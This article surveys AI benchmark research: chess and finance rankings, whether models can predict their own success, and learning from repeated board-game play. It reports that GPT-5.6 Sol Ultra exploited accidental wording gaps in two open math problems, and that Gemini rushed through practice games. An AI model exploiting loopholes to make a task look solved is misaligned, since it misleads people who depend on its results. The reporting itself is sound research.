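The Epoch Capabilities Index takes this idea literally by giving each model a single number. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks behind it, with chess puzzles among them, and it covers 264 models. The index fits a curve of this form:

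predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from the published scores. Under this formula, a model with a higher *C* should score higher on every benchmark. If the order of two models really differs between benchmarks, a single number doesn't fully describe their capabilities.

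A strong overall correlation leaves plenty of room for swaps, partly because of the range of models that it covers. Suppose each of two test scores is the sum of a shared ability and a separate ability of equal spread for each test. The correlation between the tests is then

r = shared variance / (shared variance + separate variance)

If shared ability has a standard deviation of 10 across all models since 2023, and each separate ability has one of 3, the correlation is 0.92. Among this autumn's best models, shared ability might have a standard deviation of only 2, which would lower the correlation to 0.31 even though the models and tests are the same. Chess could therefore be a fair guide to whether a model dates from 2023 or 2026 but a poor guide to which of two current models will do a given job better.

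Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed benchmark scores in 2025 and found a large general dimension and a smaller one that he called "Claudiness". Claude models were relatively strong at tasks that require using tools and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

The general dimension could exist because learning one skill helps a model with others, or because developers work on every skill at once. Either would make scores rise together. To tell them apart, someone would have to train a model on one skill and check whether the others improve, as *ChessArena* tried to do with Qwen3-8B.

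### Models that change places

Three models from earlier in 2026 show how much a model's ranking depends on the test. The index values come from Epoch AI and the chess ratings from the Princeton matches.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154.6 | 156.2 | 161.1 |
| Chess rating | 2201 | 1822 | 2071 |
| Surge AI finance tasks passed | 0.3% | 4.3% | 11.8% |
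| Surge AI healthcare tasks passed | 0.4% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Surge AI everyday answers (Elo) | 1091 | – | 1027 |

Gemini and Luna score about the same on the index. Gemini's chess rating is almost 380 points higher, more than the margins of error explain, yet it nearly always fails the finance tasks. Surge AI's finance scores are consistent with 400 attempts per model, in which case Gemini would have passed about one, Luna about 17 and Sol about 47. Sol's chess rating is no better than Gemini's, and Gemini was clearly ahead of Sol when professionals graded everyday answers. Part of the finance gap may come from effort settings, since Surge AI ran the GPT models at maximum effort and doesn't state Gemini's setting.

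Among newer models, which one scores higher also depends on the task. Gemini 4 Argon beat Claude Opus 5.5 on Surge AI's spreadsheet questions, 38.3% to 30.3%, but lost to it on healthcare tasks, 23.6% to 48.3%.

Some evidence suggests that Claude models are better at code than at chess, compared with Google's models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6% on Surge AI's test of software judgement, where Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, but Google's models lead the Lichess Classical leaderboard. Among the older models that Pleiss and colleagues tested at their lowest settings, Claude Opus 4.6 lost more than twice as many centipawns per move as Gemini 3 Flash on ordinary openings, despite a higher index value. However, a token limit hurt Claude in that study, at least on the scrambled boards, and no experiment has tested both families on chess and code under the same conditions.

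A model with a higher index value can also show no improvement. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% on a set of business cases on which the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored 88.4%. Fable's index value is about ten points higher, equal to roughly nine months of progress at the recent pace. The study suggests, as an explanation, that Anthropic had concentrated on software engineering. Scores near 90% also leave little room to improve, although the same models did much worse on a stricter measure that requires a complete answer.

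### Chollet, Marcus and the reply about training

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because anyone with enough data can produce a system that is skilled at a fixed task. In his formula, a system's score rises with the difficulty of generalising to a task and falls with the prior knowledge and experience the system needed. The formula averages this score over a range of tasks.

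The specialist networks for Slay the Spire fit Chollet's argument well. After the equivalent of millions of runs, they win twice as often as Astra, but they can't play anything else. By Chollet's measure, Astra might still be the more intelligent player if it had seen little of the sequel. But OpenAI hasn't published how much of the game was in Astra's training, so nobody outside the company can calculate the formula's denominator. The definition is therefore hard to apply to the commercial models that people most want to compare. Tests that control the amount of practice come closer to applying it, and a later section covers two of them, ARC-AGI-3 and the board game Earthborne Rangers.

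Language models still make illegal chess moves, even though they were trained on the rules and enormous numbers of games. In 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, took this as evidence that they don't build reliable world models, meaning internal records of what exists and how it changes.

Later results have weakened the chess part of this argument. With enough reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never broke the rules in full games, and GPT-5 never did on unfamiliar opening positions. A system could hardly do that without a usable record of the board. Marcus's word "reliable" still matters, though, because the lines of play Gemini wrote out often contained mistakes. His argument now fits models that answer with little written reasoning better than it fits the best reasoning models. SpireClimb can't settle whether he is right, because its screen displays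 most of what a player needs to track.

Defenders of language models reply that developers haven't bothered to train them for chess, and that scores rise when someone does. Qwen3-8B's improvement and the strength of transformers trained only on games support the second claim. These results rebut the claim that the network design rules out good chess, but they don't answer Chollet's objection that enough training can produce almost any fixed skill.

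The first half is harder to check. Models got much better at chess and Slay the Spire between 2025 and 2026, but there is no public account of developers training them for either game. OpenAI released Astra before Epoch AI published SpireClimb, so it can't have trained the model on the published benchmark, but it could have trained it on Slay the Spire or similar games. More general work on reasoning and computer use might also have been enough. If so, the improvement is evidence of general ability, and the models needed less special training than their defenders assumed.

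### Three claims that need different evidence

As the scores above show, a model can be near the top in chess and fail almost every finance task. People's skills are uneven too, and doing a tax return badly doesn't mean that a chess grandmaster lacks general ability.

The evidence mostly suggests that language models don't fail consistently on tasks unlike their training, as they would if they had no general ability at all. They play worse on unfamiliar boards, but GPT-5 with moderate reasoning still rarely broke the rules on scrambled ones unless its king was in check, and Astra won about a third of its runs in a game that was six months old.

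The chess skill of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct probably comes from its training data, and its advantage over GPT-4 most likely came from learning from more game records. A skill learned from data can still transfer to a new task, depending on how much the task can differ from the training examples before performance collapses. Measuring that difference requires knowing what the examples were. Researchers know this for small networks they train themselves, but for Gemini, Claude and GPT-6 they have to guess, or invent a game that no training text could contain.

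## Do models know what they cannot do?

A model that plays chess well but can't prepare a tax return would be easier to rely on if it could predict which tasks it will fail. It could then decline them, request help or call a chess engine (a later section covers tool use). Self-directed learning also depends on these predictions, because a model that predicts success on every task can't use its predictions to choose what to practise.

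### Overconfidence and discriminatory power

Suppose a model estimates its chance of solving each of five chess puzzles, then tries them.

| Puzzle | Estimate before trying | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Solved |
| B | 90% | Failed |
| C | 85% | Solved |
| D | 80% | Failed |
| E | 70% | Failed |

The estimates average 84%, but the model solves only 40% of the puzzles, so it is overconfident by 44 percentage points.

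We can measure discriminatory power by pairing each solved puzzle with each failed one and counting how often the solved puzzle had the higher estimate, with a tie counting as half. It did in five of the six pairs here, all except C against B. This share, 0.83, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Random estimates give 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering gives 1.

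Subtracting 44 points from every estimate would remove the average overconfidence and leave the AUROC at 0.83, so anyone with a record of past results can correct this model's estimates. A model that answered 40% every time would also have no average overconfidence, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and adding or subtracting a fixed amount could not raise it.

Two other common measures mix these qualities. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. It is 0.39 for the estimates in the table, 0.24 for an estimate of 40% on every puzzle, and 0.20 for the table's estimates lowered by 44 points. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the estimates into bands and averages the gap between confidence and success across the bands. Estimating 40% for every puzzle gives an ECE of zero here, although it is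 no use for choosing puzzles.

It also matters whether the model estimates its success before answering or afterward, when it can reread its answer. A model might be good at spotting a bad answer but poor at predicting one. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that models have meaningful information about which questions they can answer, but the models it tested are now several generations old. Most research since then has measured confidence after the answer.

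### Predicting success on 1,140 coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on how confident models are before they attempt a task. The first used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The researchers showed the model a task, told it not to solve it, warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very costly mistake, and asked for its confidence as a single percentage. The model attempted the same task in a separate session.

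The researchers switched off written reasoning for the models that have it, so that a model could not solve the task in its hidden reasoning before predicting the result.

Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning they were better than chance at telling tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. More capable Llama and GPT models didn't make better predictions than weaker ones. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident and seemed better at telling the two kinds of task apart, though most Claude models were still worse at this than several of the Llama and GPT models.

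### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In the second experiment, each model received nine contract offers in a row, each for one coding task. Correct code earned $1 and incorrect code cost $1. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. Everything stayed in its context, so it could use earlier results when judging later offers.

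Barkan and colleagues made half the contracts solvable by drawing on 271 tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each model worked through 512 sequences of nine contracts, one for each possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable contracts (2⁹ = 512).

If a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable contracts and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones,

expected profit per contract = ½ × a − ½ × b = (a − b) / 2

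If a model accepts every contract, both shares are 1 and its average profit is 0. Declining every contract also earns 0. A model with perfect self-knowledge would accept all the solvable contracts and none of the others, earning $0.50 per contract, or $4.50 over nine. Accepting half the contracts by coin toss earns nothing on average, so declining more contracts helps only if the model declines unsolvable ones more often than solvable ones.

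The models responded very differently to failure. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved most. Claude Opus 4, one of the more capable models tested, did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model remained overconfident, with average estimates above 50% even after nine contracts.

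The better profits came mostly from declining more contracts, since the models' AUROC rose only slightly. The payoff formula helps explain how this could happen. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.70, and its estimates for solvable and unsolvable tasks form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. If it accepts every contract, its ability to tell the tasks apart earns it nothing. If it sets its cut-off midway between the curves, it accepts about 64% of the solvable contracts and 36% of the unsolvable ones, and earns about $0.14 per contract, even though the order of its estimates hasn't changed. So the models that profited were mainly making better use of information they already had.

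A small fall in confidence could cause a large fall in acceptances because the models mostly accepted a contract only when their estimated chance of success was above a cut-off. With equal gains and losses, someone who only wants to maximise average profit should accept anything above 50%. The models' cut-offs were higher, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. A model with a cut-off of 80% would be treating a lost dollar as four times as important as a gained one. If its usual estimate then fell from 85% to 75%, it would refuse most of the contracts it had been accepting.

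The prompt may also have made the models cautious. It told them to decline any contract on which they weren't confident, and that accepting a contract and failing meant they had been overconfident. The experiment therefore measures how well models learn from failure when someone has already told them what the failure means. (Whether they change their play after repeated losses in a game is a matter for the next section.)

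The choice of tasks also limits the conclusions about self-knowledge. Because every model solved the solvable tasks and failed the others, a model could have earned the full $0.50 with a good sense of which coding tasks are hard for language models in general, without knowing anything about its own particular weaknesses.

### Estimates during a long task

For their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a reported problem in an existing software project. The model could make up to 70 tool calls and had to estimate its chance of success after each one, and again after submitting its work. Reasoning models were allowed to reason here, since they can't complete such a task through hidden reasoning alone.

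For most models, the estimates did not improve as the models learned more about each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten, all from OpenAI, separated successes from failures significantly better after submitting than after the first tool call. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

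The Sonnet models at first got better at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail, then got worse at it than they had been at the start. Early on, their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on those they went on to fail, which widened the gap between the two groups. By the later steps, confidence on the failed tasks was catching up.

Studies from 2026 found similar overconfidence in agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents predicted success 77% of the time and achieved it 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than those made after reviewing the finished work, though the differences weren't always significant. A model may miss errors in its finished work because the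 misunderstanding that caused them also affects its review. Asking the model to search its work for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates.

In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks averaged 77% confidence but eventually succeeded only 31% of the time. By the end, their average confidence had fallen to 65%, and their expected calibration error (ECE) had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34. At both points, the ECE was almost exactly the gap between average confidence and success rate, so the agents were too confident in practically every confidence band. Lowering all their estimates by a large amount would therefore have improved calibration, but it wouldn't have made the early estimates better at identifying the runs that would fail, which was the study's main concern.

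An agent can also have a high AUROC without noticing when a particular attempt is going badly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested small Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text. Before any special training, the version with 7 billion weights had an AUROC of 0.88 when comparing runs on different tasks. It could recognise the harder tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.65 when comparing runs on the same task, below the 0.75 achieved by counting the steps taken so far.

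### A 2026 model and 87 open problems

The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, on open problems in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study shapes. They asked it to list 100 problems that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. The model gave each problem a probability of success, and then it and parallel copies of it spent almost three weeks attempting all of them.

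The researchers dropped 13 problems, leaving 87. Eight already had solutions, three had no clear true-or-false statement, and two had accidental gaps in their wording that the model had exploited.

| Estimated chance | Problems | Average estimate | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

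The model's estimates implied about 54 solutions, and it produced 9. Its Brier score was 0.351. Someone who gave every problem a 10% chance would have scored about 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual problems.

Its ranking was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher (23.5%) and 5 of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with a limited computing budget would do well to start with the problems it rated highest, but ignore the literal values of the estimates.

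Nine successes are too few to measure the ranking ability precisely, though. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.52 to 0.91 for the AUROC. That range assumes the problems are independent, but one method solved two linked problems and another solved three. The study also can't show whether the model would recognise problems far beyond its ability, because it excluded every problem the model rated below 50%.

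Problems with high estimates often had a real feature that the model could use. Its typical error was to treat a promising reduction as nearly a full proof. It reduced the one problem rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. The model still solved 9 open problems, and the researchers verified the proofs with Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Some of these proofs assume geometric facts because Lean's library doesn't yet contain the necessary theory.

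### Two benchmarks of self-knowledge

In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) tested whether 15 models could predict their own responses. A language model can't run a copy of itself on a question before answering, so it has to estimate what it would do. The benchmark has three tests, and the researchers put the score for guessing at 50% on each.

In the first test, a model lists five words it associates with a target word, then has to identify them among several options in a new session. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 63% right. In the second, a model predicts whether it will answer or refuse about 1,000 requests, some of them dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 32% right. In nearly all the models' errors, a model predicted that it would refuse and then answered.

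The third test comes closest to predicting ability. The model ranks four multiple-choice questions from easiest to hardest for itself. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order, and smaller ones about 60%. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3%, and four comparable models without reasoning averaged 68.7%, although the reasoning models answered more of the questions correctly.

That comparison is a weaker test of self-knowledge than it seems. Ezra and colleagues ranked questions first by whether the model answered correctly and then by how many tokens it used. The reasoning models answered 88.2% correctly, so if errors are independent, only about 21% of pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. In the other 79%, the model had to predict which answer would be longer. A reasoning model could therefore be quite good at predicting its mistakes without gaining much on this test.

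*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range, with 14,381 items on topics from social customs to recognising one's own writing. The newest models it tests date from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 66.1 out of 100, followed by DeepSeek-R1 (64.2) and GPT-5 with reasoning (63.6).

Two of the 15 parts test whether a model knows what it can do, and both use difficult science and general-knowledge questions. In one, the model gives a percentage confidence with each answer, and its score is 1 minus its expected calibration error (ECE). In the other, the model answers each question and is then asked whether it knows how to solve it, yes or no. The score is the share of questions on which the model was right and said yes, or was wrong and said no.

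Neither score separately measures how well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gets 20% of the questions right and always says its answer is wrong would score 80% on the yes-or-no test. If it always gave 20% confidence, it would get a perfect score on the confidence test. Both tests also take place after the model answers, so they are weak evidence of whether it could decline a job in advance.

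Li and colleagues also tested 36 people. The lowest-scoring group, which included high-school students, beat the median model by 50.6% on self-awareness. This gap isn't a reliable measure of how well people know their abilities, because the human version of the self-awareness category kept only two parts, the yes-or-no questions and recognising one's own writing. People had scored the maximum on the writing task in a pilot, so the researchers fixed that score at 100%.

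### The missing chess experiment

No published study seems to have asked language models to forecast their own results at chess or any other board game. The closest is *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), which gave 12 models 38 kinds of task, including chess positions with a checkmate in one move. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with qualities such as the effort the task took and its ability to do it. Effort and ability ratings generally predicted mistakes better than confidence did. The best single rating had an AUROC about 7 to 10 points higher than confidence, though picking the best of several ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. These ratings were more reliable when models made them before a task. The paper pools the chess positions with mathematics tasks, so it gives no separate result for chess.

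*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) examined 34 chess engines that coding agents had written. Fifteen included a script to estimate the engine's Elo rating. Four of these estimates were within 150 points of an outside measurement, and the other eleven were too high by 200 to 1,100 points. Two of the four accurate scripts had the engine play at least 100 games against opponents at each of several levels. These results are evidence about how carefully the agents tested their work, since an engine's rating isn't a forecast of how well the agent itself would play.

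It would be easy to test whether a model can predict its own chess results. The test would use whole games, because a reasoning model could solve a single puzzle before giving its forecast, but it can't play out a game in advance without knowing its opponent's moves. Chess could also separate self-knowledge from general knowledge. In Kolasani and colleagues' engine matches, o3's score barely fell when its opponent's rating rose by 500 points, though someone who knew only the ratings would have predicted a steep fall. If o3 had predicted a small fall, that would have been good evidence that it knew something about its own play.

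### Where the estimates come from

A model's estimate of its own ability could come from an internal signal about what it knows, or from general knowledge about which tasks are hard. Researchers have found such internal signals, mainly for facts. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites work in which simple probes of a model's internal activity predicted whether it would recall a fact correctly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites research on the parts of a network that help it distinguish known entities, such as people and places, from unknown ones. A model could use a signal like this to recognize an unfamiliar chess player. It is less clear how such a signal could reveal a mistake in a five-move plan, because the plan's success depends on calculation the model hasn't done yet.

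Lindsey tested whether models can report on their internal states. He recorded the activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produced in Claude models. He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

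*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how this detection works in open models. In Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights, some internal features respond to the injection and suppress others that normally produce the answer "no". The model detected 10.8% of injections at one setting. Removing the internal pattern behind its refusals raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Ordinary questioning may therefore understate what a model can report. But noticing an injected concept is very different from noticing a missing skill, and neither study tested whether the models that were better at detecting injections could predict their own failures.

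Some self-estimates clearly rely on outside evidence. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents estimated how long their own finished runs had taken. Removing timing information from the record increased the typical error fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra and 1.9-fold for Claude Fable 5.1. When the same agents forecast their running time before a run, they mostly overestimated it, so self-predictions aren't optimistic in every respect.

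The most direct test of self-knowledge is to check whether a model predicts its own success better than another model does. If it has private information about itself, it should outpredict an equally capable outsider. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting which questions Llama would answer correctly. Qwen had an advantage because it knew more of the answers, so the paper repeated the test without showing either model Llama's response. It again found little sign of private self-knowledge.

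*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) extended the comparison to frontier models and to behaviour such as flattering users. The models' predictions matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Their predictions were no worse when the question didn't refer to them. Reasoning improved their predictions about themselves and other models in parallel, which suggests that it helped them better understand the test questions and how AI assistants generally behave.

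*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Reasoning models might gain this advantage from access to their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing, had it too. Explaining an answer is different from predicting success, so this result is compatible with the Llama one. A model may have some private information about why it chose an answer but very little about whether the answer is right.

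GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's AUROC of 0.714 could reflect knowledge of its own abilities, or the kind of judgement about open problems that any well-read mathematician or model could offer. Khaitan and colleagues tested only one model, so they had no outside forecasts to compare with its own. Either kind of knowledge would be enough for deciding which problem to try next, but the difference matters when a model has an unusual weakness, because general knowledge about hard tasks won't reveal it.

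### Training models to know their limits

*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) tried to improve a model's self-knowledge using reinforcement learning and almost no outside data. In each round, the model writes about 50 to 60 tasks that it thinks it can or cannot do, then judges eight times whether each is feasible. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority, so a 6–2 split earns 0.75 and unanimous judgements earn 1.

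The paper reports relative gains of up to 28% in accuracy and 12% in F1, a score that combines the share of a model's positive judgements that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

| Model | Consistency test, before | After 30 rounds | Outside test (F1), before | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% | 43.0% | 56.1% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.2% | 48.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |

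The consistency test closely resembles the training. A model writes tasks it considers feasible or infeasible, and the researchers check whether it later classifies them the same way. But a model can be consistent and still be wrong about its abilities. If it judged every task feasible, it would receive the full reward even if it failed them all. Kale and Dhami saw models drift towards tasks whose wording made agreement easy, and added filters to remove such tasks.

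The outside test is better evidence of transfer because its questions, 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable, came from an existing dataset, SelfAware. If F1 is calculated in the usual way for one of the two classes, a model that put every question in that class would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7%. After training, Llama still scored below that and Qwen barely above it. The test also covers only whether a question has an answer. A model could learn to recognise unanswerable questions without getting better at predicting which chess puzzles or coding tasks it will fail, and KnowRL's published results include no test of such predictions.

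Training on real outcomes avoids the problem with consistency. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* takes this approach, with training based on the Brier score. If a model's true chance of success is *p* and it states *q*, its expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of success. If that chance is 30%, stating 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while stating 80% gives 0.46. Chess could easily supply outcomes for this training, since a program can score any number of puzzles. But a model can lower its penalty considerably just by learning its average success rate, so a test of the training would also have to check whether the AUROC improves, preferably on tasks that weren't part of the training.

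## Repeated attempts without retraining

Training on real outcomes improves a model by changing its weights. A model with fixed weights can also improve over repeated attempts at a task, as long as its context includes something from the earlier attempts. Several groups measured this in 2026 and got very different results. Models that played the same board game up to 30 times in a row didn't improve, while models that worked on research and engineering problems for 12 hours improved steadily.

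### What can carry over

If a model tries to move a pinned knight and the harness replies with an error message, the model may check for pins before its next knight move because the message stays in the context. Researchers call this in-context learning.

A long series of games exceeds the maximum length of a model's context. Many harnesses handle this with compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary. The model can also save notes and other files if the harness provides storage. A full history keeps everything, including the model's wrong guesses. A summary may leave out a detail that matters later, and a note contains only what seemed important when the model wrote it. A saved program that checks for pins works the same way in every game, but the model has to run it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an experimental feature that lets GPT-6 Astra search earlier messages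 and tool outputs for details missing from its notes.

The model loses its context when the session ends, and saved files help only if a harness supplies them to the next session. Otherwise the model is likely to make the same mistakes again. A different model could also read the notes in those files and might benefit just as much.

### Learning from a text that people supply

A model can benefit from its own notes only if it can learn from a text in its context. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 500 texts containing information that models were unlikely to have seen in training. Experts invented material, altered real facts, or drew on obscure and very recent sources. One text sets out the legal system of a fictional country, and the model has to decide cases under it. Others contain the rules of a new game or the manual for a new product.

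Ten frontier models solved 17.2% of the 1,899 tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the texts, the success rate was below 1%, so when the models succeeded, they had learned what they needed from the texts. They did worst, at 11.8%, on tasks where they had to find a pattern in experimental data or work out how a simulated environment behaves. Learning a game by playing it is closer to those tasks than to applying a rule from a manual.

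The models may have learned more than their low scores suggest, because strict marking against a long checklist can fail work that is mostly right, as with the tax assignments. The average task here has 16.6 items, and a model that gets each one right 90% of the time would get them all right only about 17% of the time.

*CL-bench Life* (2026), a successor to *CL-bench*, uses messier material from group chats, personal notes and activity logs, and its results were similar. GPT-5.4 did best, solving 19.3% of tasks, and the models averaged 13.8%. Success wasn't strongly related to the length of the text, so a longer context window alone wouldn't fix the problem. In group chats, models often confused the people involved.

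More elaborate ways of handling the text haven't helped much. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods on the original *CL-bench* and found limited gains over giving the model the whole text. It also traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to something in the task or the text, mostly explicit statements, so the models had the information but didn't use all of it. These three studies predate GPT-6 Astra.

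### Thirty games of Earthborne Rangers

To test whether models could learn from their own experience, Epoch AI used Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game in which a player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and completes objectives. The game consists almost entirely of cards, so weak vision or spatial reasoning shouldn't be the main limitation. The benchmark, EBR-bench, covers the first five in-game days, which take a person two to four hours to play and include up to 21 objectives.

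Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported the first results. Each model played 10 or 30 times in a row, with access to the rulebook, a card database and a map. Epoch AI encouraged it to take notes and learn from its mistakes, and told it that only the last 20% of the games would count, so a model with 30 games could use the first 24 for practice.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 games. All three stayed far below 20 objectives, the score of an experienced human player. They compared better with new players, most of whom Epoch AI guessed would complete between 0 and 8 objectives in their first game. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those of a year earlier, but they did so from the first game.

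The models' main tactical weakness was handling fatigue, the game's form of damage. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the top of the player's deck, rather than reducing health points as damage does in many games. The day ends when the deck is empty, so fatigue also leaves the player less time.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
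| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

These figures fit a simple formula, although Epoch AI doesn't state one. A deck has 24 cards, and if the player also draws one a round,

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

By this formula, reducing fatigue from 2.1 to 1.1 would give a model more than 11 rounds a day, about 50% more. An expert deals with enemy creatures and obstacles with little fatigue before going after objectives. The models often went straight for the objectives and took avoidable fatigue, and they still did so in their last games.

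The models also experimented little with their decks, the most important choice before each game. Epoch AI estimated that the best deck might allow twice the maximum score of the worst. Four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 broad types of deck. With 24 practice games, a player could try most of them once, or try several and then practise with the best. Instead, each model used its most-used type in at least half of its practice games, and one model never used any other. Opus 4.8 tried about a quarter as many decks as the older Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.2. Gemini ended practice games 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to reach the games that counted.

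The models therefore failed at two steps that self-directed learning requires. They didn't identify fatigue as their main problem, or at least didn't act on it, and they chose their practice badly.

To test whether note-taking was limiting the models' performance, Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. With the guide, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives than in the ordinary ten-game runs. Epoch AI initially called this improvement modest for something close to an answer key. It later replaced the guide with one that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to a high score, and the improvement was larger. The models could therefore use written help, but they were better at following explicit steps than at turning general advice into good decisions. Their own notes would probably have to be just as specific to be useful.

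The July results come from only one to three runs per model, so small gains could have gone unnoticed. Epoch AI also let models run code and tried the agents Claude Code and Codex. It saw no significant improvement, but described these trials as ad hoc.

### One overpowered card

Astra, released in September, did much better. It got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's staff page *Benjamin Ou*, which summarises the update of 7 October. The card lets a player skip much of the fatigue management and travel planning that make the game hard. Earlier models had used the card, but not to its full potential. The best player in Epoch AI's human study also relied on it.

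Epoch AI considered this a legitimate way to win but banned the card on 22 September because it wanted to test learning more broadly, not just whether a model could find one trick. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's documentation, reports that the ban made no significant difference to several other frontier models. Astra's leaderboard score comes from games without the card, but the written documentation doesn't give the figure. It states that since Astra's release, frontier models have averaged above the median human and occasionally matched the best human, but not whether this includes games with the card.

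It also leaves open whether Astra improved over its games or started strong. Astra could look up every card before its first game, so it might have recognised the card's power from reading alone. Or it might have discovered that power during practice, which would be learning from experience. The benchmark's main score is the better of the last two games in a run, so it could be the same either way. Game-by-game scores would settle this, but Epoch AI stopped publishing those charts in September and now analyses them internally.

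For other models there is better evidence of learning. Since late July, Epoch AI has compared a long run with a separate run of only two games, in which the model knows that both games count. The difference is the learning score:

learning score = best of the last two games in a long run − best of two games without practice

Both parts take the better of two games, so that kind of luck should cancel out on average. In July, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives after practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models were completing two or three more. The July finding that models don't learn from repeated play no longer holds for the best models.

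More practice doesn't seem to help the others. Epoch AI tried runs of 18 games and dropped them because the extra games had little effect. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, found that models left contradictions in their notes, which they filled with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. It suggested forcing models to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it is measuring, but it agreed that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn.

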